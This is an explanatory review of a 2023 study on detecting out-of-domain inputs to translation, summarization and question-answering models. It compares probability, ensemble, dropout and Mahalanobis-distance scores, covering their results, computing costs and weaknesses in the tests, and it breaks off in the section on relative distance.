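# The 2023 study by Artem Shelmanov and colleagues on out-of-domain detection for sequence-to-sequence models

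## The task and the classifier research behind it

Out-of-domain detection means recognising that an input is unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A translation system trained on news text, for example, will still produce output when given internet slang or a sentence in the wrong language. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) studied how models for translation, summarization and question answering could detect such inputs with little computation. The strongest known methods used an ensemble, several models trained for the same task, and treated disagreement among them as a sign that an input might be out-of-domain. The researchers found that a distance computed inside a single model often detected these inputs better, with much less computation.

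The paper has eight authors. Artem Vazhentsev, Akim Tsvigun and Roman Vashurin contributed equally, and the others are Sergey Petrakov, Daniil Vasilev, Maxim Panov, Alexander Panchenko and Artem Shelmanov, who is listed last. Shelmanov lists Vazhentsev as a master's and doctoral student whom he and Panchenko jointly supervised from 2021 to 2025. The paper grew out of several years of work on text classifiers.

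### Models, scores and thresholds

A sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder, which reads the input text, and a decoder, which writes the output text. Both handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder turns each input token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that also reflects the surrounding text. Averaging these vectors gives one embedding for the whole input. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the system picks one, and that token becomes part of the context for the next step.

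A detector computes an uncertainty score U(x) for each input x and flags x as out-of-domain if U(x) exceeds a threshold δ. The operator might then refuse the flagged input, send it to a person or pass it to a stronger system.

An obvious candidate for U(x) is a probability score, which is high when the model gives low probability to its own output. This score can miss out-of-domain inputs. In an example from Vazhentsev and colleagues, an English-to-German model received a French sentence and copied it unchanged into the output, with high probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probability score was only 0.05, indicating little uncertainty, while the distance between the encoder's embedding of the sentence and those of the training data was 0.97.

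Another option is to collect examples of in-domain and out-of-domain inputs, label them, and train a detector to tell them apart. The 2023 authors decided against it because such a detector is limited in its turn: it learns the kinds of out-of-domain text that somebody thought to collect, and users will send other kinds. Collecting them is also hard work. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, blame the variety of wording and style in what people type, and Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, count the lack of representative examples among the main difficulties of the field. ("Out-of-distribution" means the same as "out-of-domain" here.)

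This argument works against a narrow collection of labelled examples but is weaker against a broad one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, took a model that summarizes BBC articles and trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of its training articles from those of general web text, without anyone having to label out-of-domain articles. The classifier scored 0.997 at separating BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A plain distance from the training embeddings scored 0.651. The same method failed on legal texts in translation (0.485), but so did every other method in that comparison.

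Without out-of-domain examples, the threshold has to come from in-domain data alone. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, set theirs so that at least 80% of in-domain inputs pass. They chose such a low figure because even well-prepared datasets can contain a significant share of outliers.

### AU-ROC and the false-alarm problem

Researchers mostly compare scores without choosing a single threshold δ. They vary δ across the full range of scores and plot the share of out-of-domain inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-domain inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under this curve, the AU-ROC, equals the chance that a random out-of-domain input scores higher than a random in-domain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

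An AU-ROC close to 0 means that a score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. In one of the 2023 tests, the in-domain data were film reviews and the out-of-domain data were BBC news articles. An ensemble score had an AU-ROC of 0.10, so in nine random pairs out of ten the news article looked like the safer input. The encoder distance had an AU-ROC of 1.0. Reversing the ensemble score would have raised its AU-ROC to 0.90 on this test. But when Vazhentsev and colleagues swapped the two datasets, the same score had an AU-ROC of 0.88 without being reversed, and reversing it would have lowered that to 0.12. An operator who has no out-of-domain examples cannot tell whether to reverse the score.

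A detector with a high AU-ROC can still raise many false alarms, because the measure doesn't account for how rare out-of-domain inputs are. If 20 of 1,000 requests are out-of-domain, a threshold that passes 95% of the normal requests and catches 90% of the others raises 49 false alarms and 18 correct ones, so only about 27% of the alarms are right. Under the 80% rule from *RAINPROOF*, the false alarms could reach 196. This effect is easy to miss in benchmarks, since they usually contain far more out-of-domain inputs than a working system would meet. Shelmanov and colleagues, for instance, enlarged any out-of-domain test set that was smaller than the in-domain one until the two were equal, as far as the available texts allowed.

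### Distances in classifiers

The distance measure that did well in the 2023 study came from image classification. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's last outputs into probabilities that sum to one over a fixed list of classes. If a picture shows something that is not on the list, the softmax still divides the full probability among the listed classes, and may well assign nearly all of it to one of them.

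In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) took a trained network, collected the embeddings of its training images from the layer before the output, and fitted a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each class. Each class had its own centre, but all classes shared one covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and which dimensions vary together. The score for a new image was its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little.

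Lee and colleagues assumed that the embeddings of each class are roughly Gaussian. They pointed out that if classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix, the probability of each class given the embedding has exactly the form of a softmax. A softmax does not imply Gaussian classes, however, so this only makes the assumption plausible. They therefore tested it by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest centre, which was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax.

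For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with pictures from the LSUN collection as out-of-domain images, the new method detected 90.9% of the out-of-domain images when 95% of normal ones passed. The best earlier method detected 45.6%. The new method included two refinements: a slight alteration of each image before scoring, and a weighted combination of distances from several layers. In another test, with CIFAR-10 as in-domain data and photographed house numbers as out-of-domain images, the two refinements together raised detection from 54.5% with the plain distance to 96.4%, compared with 32.5% for the softmax probability. Work on text has largely used the plain distance.

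Podolskiy and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to dialogue systems, where a classifier sorts each request into an intent, such as asking for the weather, and should reject requests that fit none. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, they compared scores from RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder that they trained further on the in-domain intents. Over ten runs, the distance had an average AU-ROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for the softmax probability. The difference is clearer in the false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-domain requests, the distance wrongly flagged 6.8% of in-domain requests and the softmax probability 11.6%. Even at 6.8%, more than three in four alarms would be false if only 20 in 1,000 requests were out-of-domain.

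Podolskiy and colleagues give a geometrical explanation. Further training on the intents pulls the requests of each intent into a tight cluster, and the clusters together take up only a small part of the directions in the embedding space. Out-of-domain requests differ from them in the remaining directions, where in-domain requests hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions heavy weight. The method therefore depends on the quality of the embeddings. With an older convolutional network on another dataset, SNIPS, the distance had an AU-ROC of 0.871, below the softmax probability's 0.937. The method also has trouble with out-of-domain requests that closely resemble a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one aloud.

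The covariance matrix is another weak point, because it is hard to estimate from little data. For embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, the matrix has about 295,000 separate entries, and a handful of examples per intent is too few to estimate them reliably. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) replaces the standard estimate with a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the measured values towards a simpler pattern, and tests the change with five examples per intent.

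### Cheap substitutes for ensembles

Shelmanov, Panov, Panchenko and others had previously worked on a related problem, predicting when a text classifier will make a mistake. Ensembles did this well but required a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout is a known way to imitate an ensemble with a single network. It makes repeated predictions, each with a different random selection of the network's units switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary.

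Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, tested this on ELECTRA, a pretrained encoder with 110 million parameters. With 20 passes and dropout in all layers, the AU-ROC for detecting errors rose by up to 0.075 over the softmax probability. The largest gain, from a baseline of 0.786, was on MRPC, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Processing the MRPC test cases took 30.2 seconds instead of 1.4. Restricting dropout to the last layer removed nearly all of the extra time but made detection worse than using no dropout. A variant that chose units with weakly correlated activity added less than 10% to the processing time when applied to ELECTRA's last layer. It improved detection on two of the three datasets, but by less than dropout in all layers did.

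A year later, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the comparison in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (2022), which shares five authors with the 2023 paper. To adapt training to this distance, they limited how far the classification layer can stretch the space and added a penalty that draws examples of the same class together and pushes classes apart. They then trained ELECTRA on MRPC with six random seeds and simulated sending the most uncertain cases to a person who always answers correctly.

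| Method | Accuracy with 20% of cases referred | Accuracy with 40% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Ensemble | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| Modified Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 98.5% |

With no cases referred, accuracy was 88.4%. The distance does better than the ensemble at 40% and worse at 20%, and on the paper's summary measure of accumulated errors, their difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The distance seems to have matched the ensemble on this dataset while requiring only one model instead of several.

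The distance did not match the ensemble in named entity recognition, where the model labels each token, for example as part of a person's name or a place name. The ensemble clearly beat the softmax probability on this task, while the distance did slightly worse than the softmax probability. Text generation also involves one prediction per token, so the result suggested that the distance might do poorly there too. It was not decisive, though, because some errors come from ambiguous inputs that look just like the training data. Measuring distance from the training data can't reveal that ambiguity, but out-of-domain detection only requires finding unfamiliar inputs.

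### What text generation changes

Lee and colleagues' method uses a separate Gaussian for each class, but translations don't belong to classes. Darrin and colleagues call per-class detection "a priori impossible in text generation", because the only available classes would be the tokens, and the vocabulary is about a hundred times larger than the usual list of classes.

The alternative is to fit a single Gaussian to all the training data. Podolskiy and colleagues had already tried a version with one centre for all intents, and it did about as well as the version with a centre per intent. That result may not carry over to translation models, because their embeddings came from a network trained to sort requests into intents, and a translation model has had no such training. Darrin and colleagues object that a single Gaussian assumes a single cluster, and report that the embeddings of generation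 models do not form one. Ren and colleagues did use this approach, fitting one Gaussian to the input embeddings and another to the output embeddings. Their paper came out in September 2022, so the 2023 paper's statement that nobody had yet applied such density methods to sequence-to-sequence models was out of date when it appeared.

The other change concerns the probability and ensemble scores. A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a decoder makes one per output token, each dependent on the tokens before it, and these predictions have to be combined. Multiplying the probabilities penalizes length. At 0.9 per token, an output of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12. Averaging over the tokens removes that effect but doesn't fix a worse problem, that a model can produce a useless text and assign it a high probability. The BBC summarizer of Ren and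 colleagues sometimes summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", and its average token probabilities gave an AU-ROC of 0.424 for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, slightly worse than chance.

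## How each detector computes its score

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared three families of scores. Probability scores use only the probabilities that one model gives to its output tokens. Ensemble scores use predictions from several models. Density scores use the embeddings inside one model and texts from its training data.

### Probability scores

A sequence-to-sequence model gives an output y of L tokens the probability

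P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, x)

To keep long outputs from looking uncertain merely because they are long, Vazhentsev and colleagues take the L-th root of this product and subtract it from 1:

U = 1 − P(y | x)^(1/L)

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an output the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, the cube root of that is 0.71, and the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

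This score depends only on the tokens that the model picked, while entropy also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. The entropy at one position, in nats, is −Σ p ln p, summed over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other half, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but if fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, it is 2.65 nats. The entropy score for an output is the average over its positions.

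Both scores describe a single output, but translation systems usually produce several candidates. They run a beam search, which extends a handful of partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. A detector can score only the best candidate or average over the whole beam. An average needs weights, because the beam contains each candidate once, however probable it is. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, weight the candidates by their probability. The 2023 paper does the same with the length-normalised probability, P̄ = P^(1/L):

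U(x) = Σ w_b U(y_b), where w_b = P̄(y_b) / Σ P̄(y_j)

If two candidates have P̄ values of 0.71 and 0.50, their weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and the weighted average score is 0.38. The score for the best candidate alone would be 0.29.

Length normalisation makes these weights much more even. If two candidates have 20 tokens each, with a probability of 0.8 for every token in one and 0.7 in the other, their full probabilities differ by a factor of 14, and the better candidate gets 94% of the weight. With normalised probabilities, it gets 53%. Malinin and Gales found that more even weights helped in translation and hurt in speech recognition. They suggest this is because a sentence can have several good translations, so the competing candidates carry useful information, whereas a recording has only one correct transcript.

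### Ensemble scores

The models in an ensemble start from different random weights. Training pushes them towards the same answers on the training data, but they can still disagree on other kinds of input. Ensemble scores are meant to measure this disagreement separately from the uncertainty that arises when a sentence has several good translations.

Malinin and Gales average the models' predictions and take the entropy of this average as the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' predictions leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree. The following table shows this calculation for two models and a vocabulary of two tokens.

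| Model A | Model B | Total uncertainty | Average entropy of A and B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same whether the models disagree or both give the two tokens equal probability. Mutual information is high only when the models disagree, which makes it the more natural score for out-of-domain detection. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that two models that agree give a score of 0 even when both are wrong.

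For a whole output, nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. The usual shortcut computes the mutual information at each position of the ensemble's own outputs and averages it. Malinin and Gales point out that this average doesn't approach the true value for whole outputs, however many outputs it covers, because the exact calculation needs samples from each model separately. They therefore introduced reverse mutual information, which they can estimate properly from the ensemble's own outputs. For one output and M models it is

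(1/M) Σ (1/L) ln [P(y | x) / P(y | x, model i)]

and the detector averages this over the beam. The value is high when individual models give the output much less probability than the ensemble does.

In one test, an ensemble of ten English-to-German models received French sentences and copied them into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty therefore had an AU-ROC of only 0.22, well below chance, while reverse mutual information reached 0.80. The models all tended to copy the French, but they evidently gave the copies different probabilities.

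There are also two ways to average the models' probabilities, either token by token or over whole outputs. If model A gives the two tokens of an output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.1 and 0.9, averaging by token yields 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging whole outputs yields 0.09. In English-to-German translation, Malinin and Gales got slightly better results by token. That ensemble scored 30.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a human translation, against 29.9 for averaging whole outputs and 28.8 for a single model.

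Vazhentsev and colleagues generated outputs by the token method but computed scores both ways. Their translation results list 14 ensemble scores and four density scores, so the ensembles had more chances to produce the best-performing score. The 2023 appendix omits the minus sign from its formula for the total uncertainty of whole outputs, which matters to anyone reimplementing the scores from it.

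### BLEUVar

BLEUVar gets a similar signal from one model. It uses Monte Carlo dropout: the system translates the input N times, each time with different units switched off (a dropout mask), and compares every translation with every other:

BLEUVar = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))²

BLEU here runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical texts. Suppose two of three translations are identical and the third has a BLEU of 0.4 with each of them. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so four comparisons contribute 0.36 each. The total score is 1.44. Three identical translations would score 0.

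Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) introduced this score in *Wat zei je?* and tested it by giving Dutch sentences to a German-to-English model. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the input looks plausible to someone who speaks neither. On a scale where 10,000 means no overlap, the score averaged between 1,503 and 2,794 for German sentences, depending on their length, and between 4,772 and 7,043 for Dutch sentences. The model responded to the Dutch with erratic text full of repeated fragments, and this text differed under each mask.

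If the model copies the input under every dropout mask, all the translations match and the score is 0. Malinin and Gales tried a variant that compares the outputs of different models in an ensemble, and it had an AU-ROC of 0.47 on the French sentences that their models tended to copy. They also expected a bias towards long outputs, which have more places to differ. Correct translations with different wording also raise the score, because BLEU compares words rather than meanings. Xiao and colleagues warn that dropout may underestimate the model's uncertainty and so miss some out-of-domain inputs.

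### Density scores

The density scores ignore the output probabilities altogether. Vazhentsev and colleagues average the embeddings from the last layer of the encoder over the input tokens, or those from the last layer of the decoder over the output tokens. This gives one vector h(x) per text. From the vectors of the training texts they compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, and the score of a new input is

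U(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Lee and colleagues applied this formula class by class. Strictly speaking, it gives the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but leaving out the square root doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the AU-ROC.

To see why the scaling matters, suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of the usual several hundred, with the centre at (2, 1), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The point (4, 1) lies 2 units from the centre along the first axis, so its score is 2²/4 = 1. The point (2, 2) lies only 1 unit from the centre, along the second axis, but its score is 1²/0.25 = 4 because the training data vary so little in that direction that a shift of 1 is unusual.

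The score also depends on the correlation between the two numbers. Suppose both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.9, and the centre is at (0, 0). The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre, and neither has an unusual value on either axis. But (1, 1) scores 1.05 and (1, −1) scores 20, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together in the training data.

Ren and colleagues note that the score equals the negative log-likelihood of the embedding under a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, apart from a constant and a factor of two. A high score therefore means the fitted Gaussian has low density at that embedding, which gives the family its name. Unlike the version described in the 2023 paper, theirs fits the output-side Gaussian to the embeddings of human-written reference outputs and then scores the outputs that the model generates. They fit the Gaussians on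 10,000 training examples for summarization and 100,000 for translation.

### Robust density estimation

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested robust density estimation, a refined version of this distance. Yoo, Jang and colleagues introduced it in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) to catch texts in which an attacker had swapped words to mislead a classifier. They saw two problems with the plain Gaussian.

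The covariance matrix may be nearly impossible to invert reliably. In the embeddings of RoBERTa and BERT, a similar encoder, Yoo and colleagues found directions with a variance of about 10⁻¹². The formula divides by the variance, so a shift of one thousandth in such a direction adds a million to the score. To avoid this, they reduced the 768 numbers of each embedding to 100 with kernel PCA, a non-linear form of principal component analysis. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest.

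The other problem is that a few outliers among the training texts can pull the mean towards them and stretch the covariance matrix, so that odd inputs no longer stand out. The Minimum Covariance Determinant, a method from the 1980s, addresses this. It searches for the subset of training points that fills the smallest volume, using slightly more than half of the points by default, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. Estimating all the parameters took about 25 seconds.

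In one test, with BERT classifying short film reviews, the plain Gaussian detected attacks with an AU-ROC of 0.798. Reducing the dimensions raised this to 0.863, and adding the outlier-resistant fit raised it to 0.877. The full method had the highest AU-ROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

These gains may not carry over to out-of-domain detection, because reducing the dimensions can remove the signal that a detector needs. In the earlier example, keeping only the direction with variance 4 would give the point (2, 2) a score of 0, since the point differs from the centre only in the discarded direction. The out-of-domain dialogue requests that Podolskiy and colleagues studied also stood out in low-variance directions.

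### Choosing the embedding

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared embeddings from the encoder and the decoder. They combined the token embeddings by taking either the mean or the maximum in each dimension, and used either the last layer or an average over all layers. The table shows the AU-ROC for their English-to-Russian model. The out-of-domain inputs were comments from Reddit and transcripts from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks.

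| Embedding | Encoder, LibriSpeech | Encoder, Reddit | Decoder, LibriSpeech | Decoder, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, last layer | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximum, last layer | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Mean, all layers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Maximum, all layers | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

With the same model and distance formula, results on LibriSpeech range from 0.13, far below chance, to 0.86. The English-to-German model's results varied less on these transcripts, with all four encoder variants scoring at least 0.98.

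The group used the mean of the last layer in all its other experiments. For the encoder, this choice was best or tied for best in six of the seven comparisons across translation and question answering. The exception was English-to-Russian with Reddit, where averaging over all layers did slightly better. The encoder's last-layer mean also beat the decoder's in all seven. The comparison did not include summarization.

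An operator without out-of-domain examples could not run such a comparison and would have to assume that the group's choice works for a new model. The comparison also used some of the same out-of-domain datasets as the main tests, so it is not independent evidence that the choice generalises.

### Computing costs

Shelmanov and colleagues timed each method on the English-to-German model, using ordinary test sentences as in-domain data and sentences with scrambled word order as out-of-domain data.

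| Method | Running the models (seconds) | Computing the score (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability scores | 834 | 0 | 834 |
| Mahalanobis distance, encoder | 150 | 2 | 152 |
| Robust density estimation, encoder | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| BLEUVar | 4,053 | 57 | 4,110 |
| Ensemble scores | 9,533 | 0 | 9,533 |

The 834 seconds are the time a single model takes to generate its translations, which a translation system has to do anyway. The density scores needed a separate 150-second pass to obtain the embeddings, plus the time to compute the distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues put this overhead at "18-20%", which is the density total divided by the generation time. The encoder distance took 152 seconds in total, or 18%, and the slowest density score took 170 seconds, or 20%. Translating the sentences and checking them with the encoder distance therefore takes about 986 seconds.

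This overhead could be smaller in practice. Ren and colleagues take the embeddings from the generation pass, which leaves only the distance to compute. In the 2023 timings, that would take 2 seconds, or 0.2% of the generation time. A system could also compute the encoder distance before generating any output and skip translating the inputs it rejects, but the decoder distance can't be computed until there is an output.

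The ratio of scoring time to generation time also depends on the task. In question answering, it was 35% (730 seconds for the density scores and 2,087 for ordinary generation), though both times varied widely between runs.

The ensemble took 11.4 times as long as the single model. It had only five members, so some of that time is probably due to the implementation rather than the method. Even at five times the single model's 834 seconds, it would have taken 27 times as long as computing the encoder distance.

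Training adds much more computation. For each translation task, the group trained five copies of mBART, a multilingual model with 611 million parameters, for 100,000 steps each. Training and running the models took about 1,392 GPU hours for English-to-German and 1,592 for English-to-Russian. If training accounted for nearly all of the English-to-German figure, each model took about 280 hours, and a density score, which needs only one model, would have saved about 1,100 hours. The summarization model, BART, has only 139 million parameters. The group trained 25 copies per dataset to build five ensembles, which took between 15 and 150 GPU hours per dataset.

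Density scores also need little memory. For mBART's embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the covariance matrix has about a million entries, while each additional ensemble member has 611 million parameters. The main practical requirement for density scores is data. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library from the same group, rates them as low in computation and memory but lists the need for the model's training data as a drawback. Probability scores don't need this data, so someone who downloads a model without it can compute token probabilities at once, but has to find suitable reference texts before computing a distance.

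## What the tests found

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran 30 tests. Each one mixed ordinary test inputs from an in-domain dataset with one kind of out-of-domain input: in-domain texts with their tokens shuffled, texts from another domain, or texts in another language. The Mahalanobis distance of the encoder embedding matched or beat every probability score, every ensemble score and BLEUVar in 26 of the 30 tests. Three of the four exceptions came from one translation model. But a much simpler check could have caught many of the out-of-domain inputs.

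### Translation

The group trained mBART on data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, using the 2017 set for English-to-German and the 2020 set for English-to-Russian. The out-of-domain inputs were shuffled sentences, French sentences, LibriSpeech transcripts and Reddit comments. Results for single models are averages over five random seeds. Five models make only one ensemble, so the ensemble results have no estimate of random variation.

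The table shows the AU-ROC for each test. The ensemble column gives the result for whichever of the 14 ensemble scores did best on that test, which favors the ensembles.

| Model and out-of-domain input | Probability score (beam average) | Best ensemble score | Encoder distance | Robust density estimation, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, shuffled | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| German, French text | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
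| German, LibriSpeech | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| German, Reddit | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Russian, shuffled | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Russian, French text | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Russian, LibriSpeech | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Russian, Reddit | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With the English-to-German model, the encoder distance did best on all four kinds of input. The probability score did worse than chance on French because the model sometimes copies a French sentence with high confidence, as in the earlier example. The model also copied some shuffled English with high confidence, such as "just timees did in Hind They so as.d emerge", which had a probability score of 0.17 and an encoder distance of 0.94.

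An ensemble doesn't help detect out-of-domain input if all its members copy that input confidently. On French input, the four versions of total uncertainty had AU-ROCs between 0.17 and 0.40. Scores that measure disagreement did better, and one form of reverse mutual information reached 0.86, consistent with Malinin and Gales's earlier findings for French sentences. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that most ensemble methods did worse than chance in this test, but in their full results, seven of the 14 scored below 0.5, the chance level.

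By contrast, the English-to-Russian model's plain probability score beat the encoder distance on three of the four kinds of input, including French. This may be partly because the model has learned to write Cyrillic, so it should give a low probability to a word-for-word copy of a French sentence. It even turned "Lmfaooo" in a Reddit comment into Cyrillic letters.

The paper's discussion doesn't match these figures. It describes the Mahalanobis distance as close to optimal on LibriSpeech for both models and better than all the ensemble methods. For the Russian model, however, the distance had an AU-ROC of 0.86, while the probability score and the best ensemble score both had 0.97. That description would fit robust density estimation, which reached 1.00. The authors acknowledge that density scores were "slightly" worse for this model on French and Reddit, where the encoder distance trailed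 the best ensemble score by 0.14 and 0.09.

Robust density estimation beat the plain encoder distance in only three of the 30 tests, all with the Russian model. Its extra steps seem to have made detection worse overall here, perhaps because reducing the dimensions discarded some useful information.

When the ensemble models' probabilities are averaged token by token, three measures of disagreement have identical AU-ROCs in all eight translation tests, even though their formulas differ. This can happen if the models disagree only slightly, because the three formulas then become nearly proportional. Because their results match, the 14 ensemble scores amount to fewer than 14 independent attempts.

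### Summarization

For summarization, the group trained BART-base on each of four datasets: BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, emails with their subject lines, film reviews with a statement of the critics' consensus, and debate arguments with their topics. For each in-domain dataset, the out-of-domain inputs were the other three datasets and its own shuffled texts, for a total of 16 tests. The next table gives the range of AU-ROCs over the other three datasets, leaving out the shuffled texts.

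| Training data | Probability score (beam average) | Ensemble mutual information | BLEUVar | Encoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 0.76–0.94 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.71–0.92 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Film reviews | 0.22–0.34 | 0.10–0.68 | 0.64–0.78 | 1.00 |
| Emails | 0.68–0.73 | 0.46–0.68 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Debate arguments | 0.67–0.73 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.98–0.99 |

This is the study's strongest evidence for the distance. The encoder distance lost only one test, the BBC model with film reviews as out-of-domain input, where its AU-ROC was 0.87 and one ensemble score had 0.91. The decoder distance did better than both, at 0.95. The probability score also detected shuffled texts well, with AU-ROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, and the encoder distance's AU-ROC on them rounded to 1.

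Vazhentsev and colleagues don't explain why the probability score fails so badly for the film-review model. One possibility is that the model's uncertainty is high even on film reviews. It has to condense about 970 tokens of critics' opinions into one sentence, and many sentences would be acceptable. It also had only 2,685 training examples. If an unfamiliar text, such as an email or a news article, has fewer plausible outputs, it gets a lower uncertainty score than the film reviews.

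### Question answering

The question-answering tests used T5-small, a model of 77 million parameters that others had already trained to answer questions, and the group did not train it further. The in-domain data were either Simple Questions or the English part of RuBQ 2.0, which consists of machine translations of Russian questions. The out-of-domain inputs were Russian versions of the questions, shuffled versions, and questions from Mintaka, a dataset of more complex questions. Because the group had only one model, they could not average over seeds, so they estimated the variation by bootstrapping, which here meant repeating the calculation on five random resamples of the data.

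The encoder distance had AU-ROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 across the six tests. On Russian questions it scored 1.00, while one version of total uncertainty scored 0.02, meaning it ranked the inputs almost exactly backwards. The authors suggest that a model trained mostly on English responds to Russian with a default output that reflects token frequency rather than the question's content.

The result for Mintaka against Simple Questions is just as lopsided, with the distance scoring 0.99 and all the probability and ensemble scores falling between 0.46 and 0.53. But this comparison is not quite fair. T5 had no further training on Simple Questions, so there is little reason for its own uncertainty to be lower there than on Mintaka. The distance has an advantage because it uses reference questions that the other scores don't use. It detected that a question did not come from the reference dataset,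 which is useful but differs from detecting that the question is unfamiliar to the model.

Vazhentsev and colleagues don't report which questions they fitted the Gaussian to. Simple Questions has 19,481 training questions, but their dataset statistics list no training split for RuBQ 2.0, only 580 validation and 2,330 test questions. The 580 validation questions would barely be enough to estimate a covariance matrix for T5-small's 512-dimensional embeddings. If they used the test questions, those would lie closer to the Gaussian's centre than new questions from the same source, and the AU-ROC would be too high.

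The authors call the ensemble in the question-answering tests an "MC ensemble" and mention no separately trained T5 models, so it was probably one model run repeatedly with dropout. The timings support this, since the ensemble scores took 7,925 seconds and BLEUVar, which does use dropout, took 7,875. If so, these tests compare the distance with an approximation of an ensemble rather than a real one.

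### How hard the tests were

Fourteen of the 30 tests used shuffled text, text in another language or LibriSpeech transcripts. Standard language-identification software would catch the French and Russian. The paper's LibriSpeech examples, such as "NO ITS NOT TOO SOON", are all in capitals with no punctuation, so a rule that counts capital letters would catch them. The group chose these transcripts to represent spoken language, but a detector could score 1.00 on them without using any feature of spoken language. Shuffling tokens rather than whole words produces fragments like "timees", which a spelling checker would flag.

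The summarization datasets differ in document length as well as subject. The film reviews average 973 tokens per document, the BBC articles 455, the debate arguments 217 and the emails 166. Counting tokens would probably separate many film reviews from emails, though the averages don't show how much the lengths overlap.

Vazhentsev and colleagues did not compare the distance with any of these simple checks. The distance still has an advantage, because one score covers every case. But a perfect score on capitalised transcripts is weak evidence that the detector would detect a subtle change of domain. Reddit comments were a closer test of that because they are ordinary English in an informal style, and the encoder distance scored only 0.75 and 0.72 on them.

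### Nearby domains and the relative distance

Ren and colleagues had applied the same distance to sequence-to-sequence models the year before, and they distinguished nearby domains from distant ones. For their BBC summarizer, news from other publishers was nearby and online chat was distant. The plain input distance was nearly perfect on dialogues (0.995) but much weaker on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

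They improved it by subtracting a second distance:

relative distance = distance from the in-domain data − distance from background data

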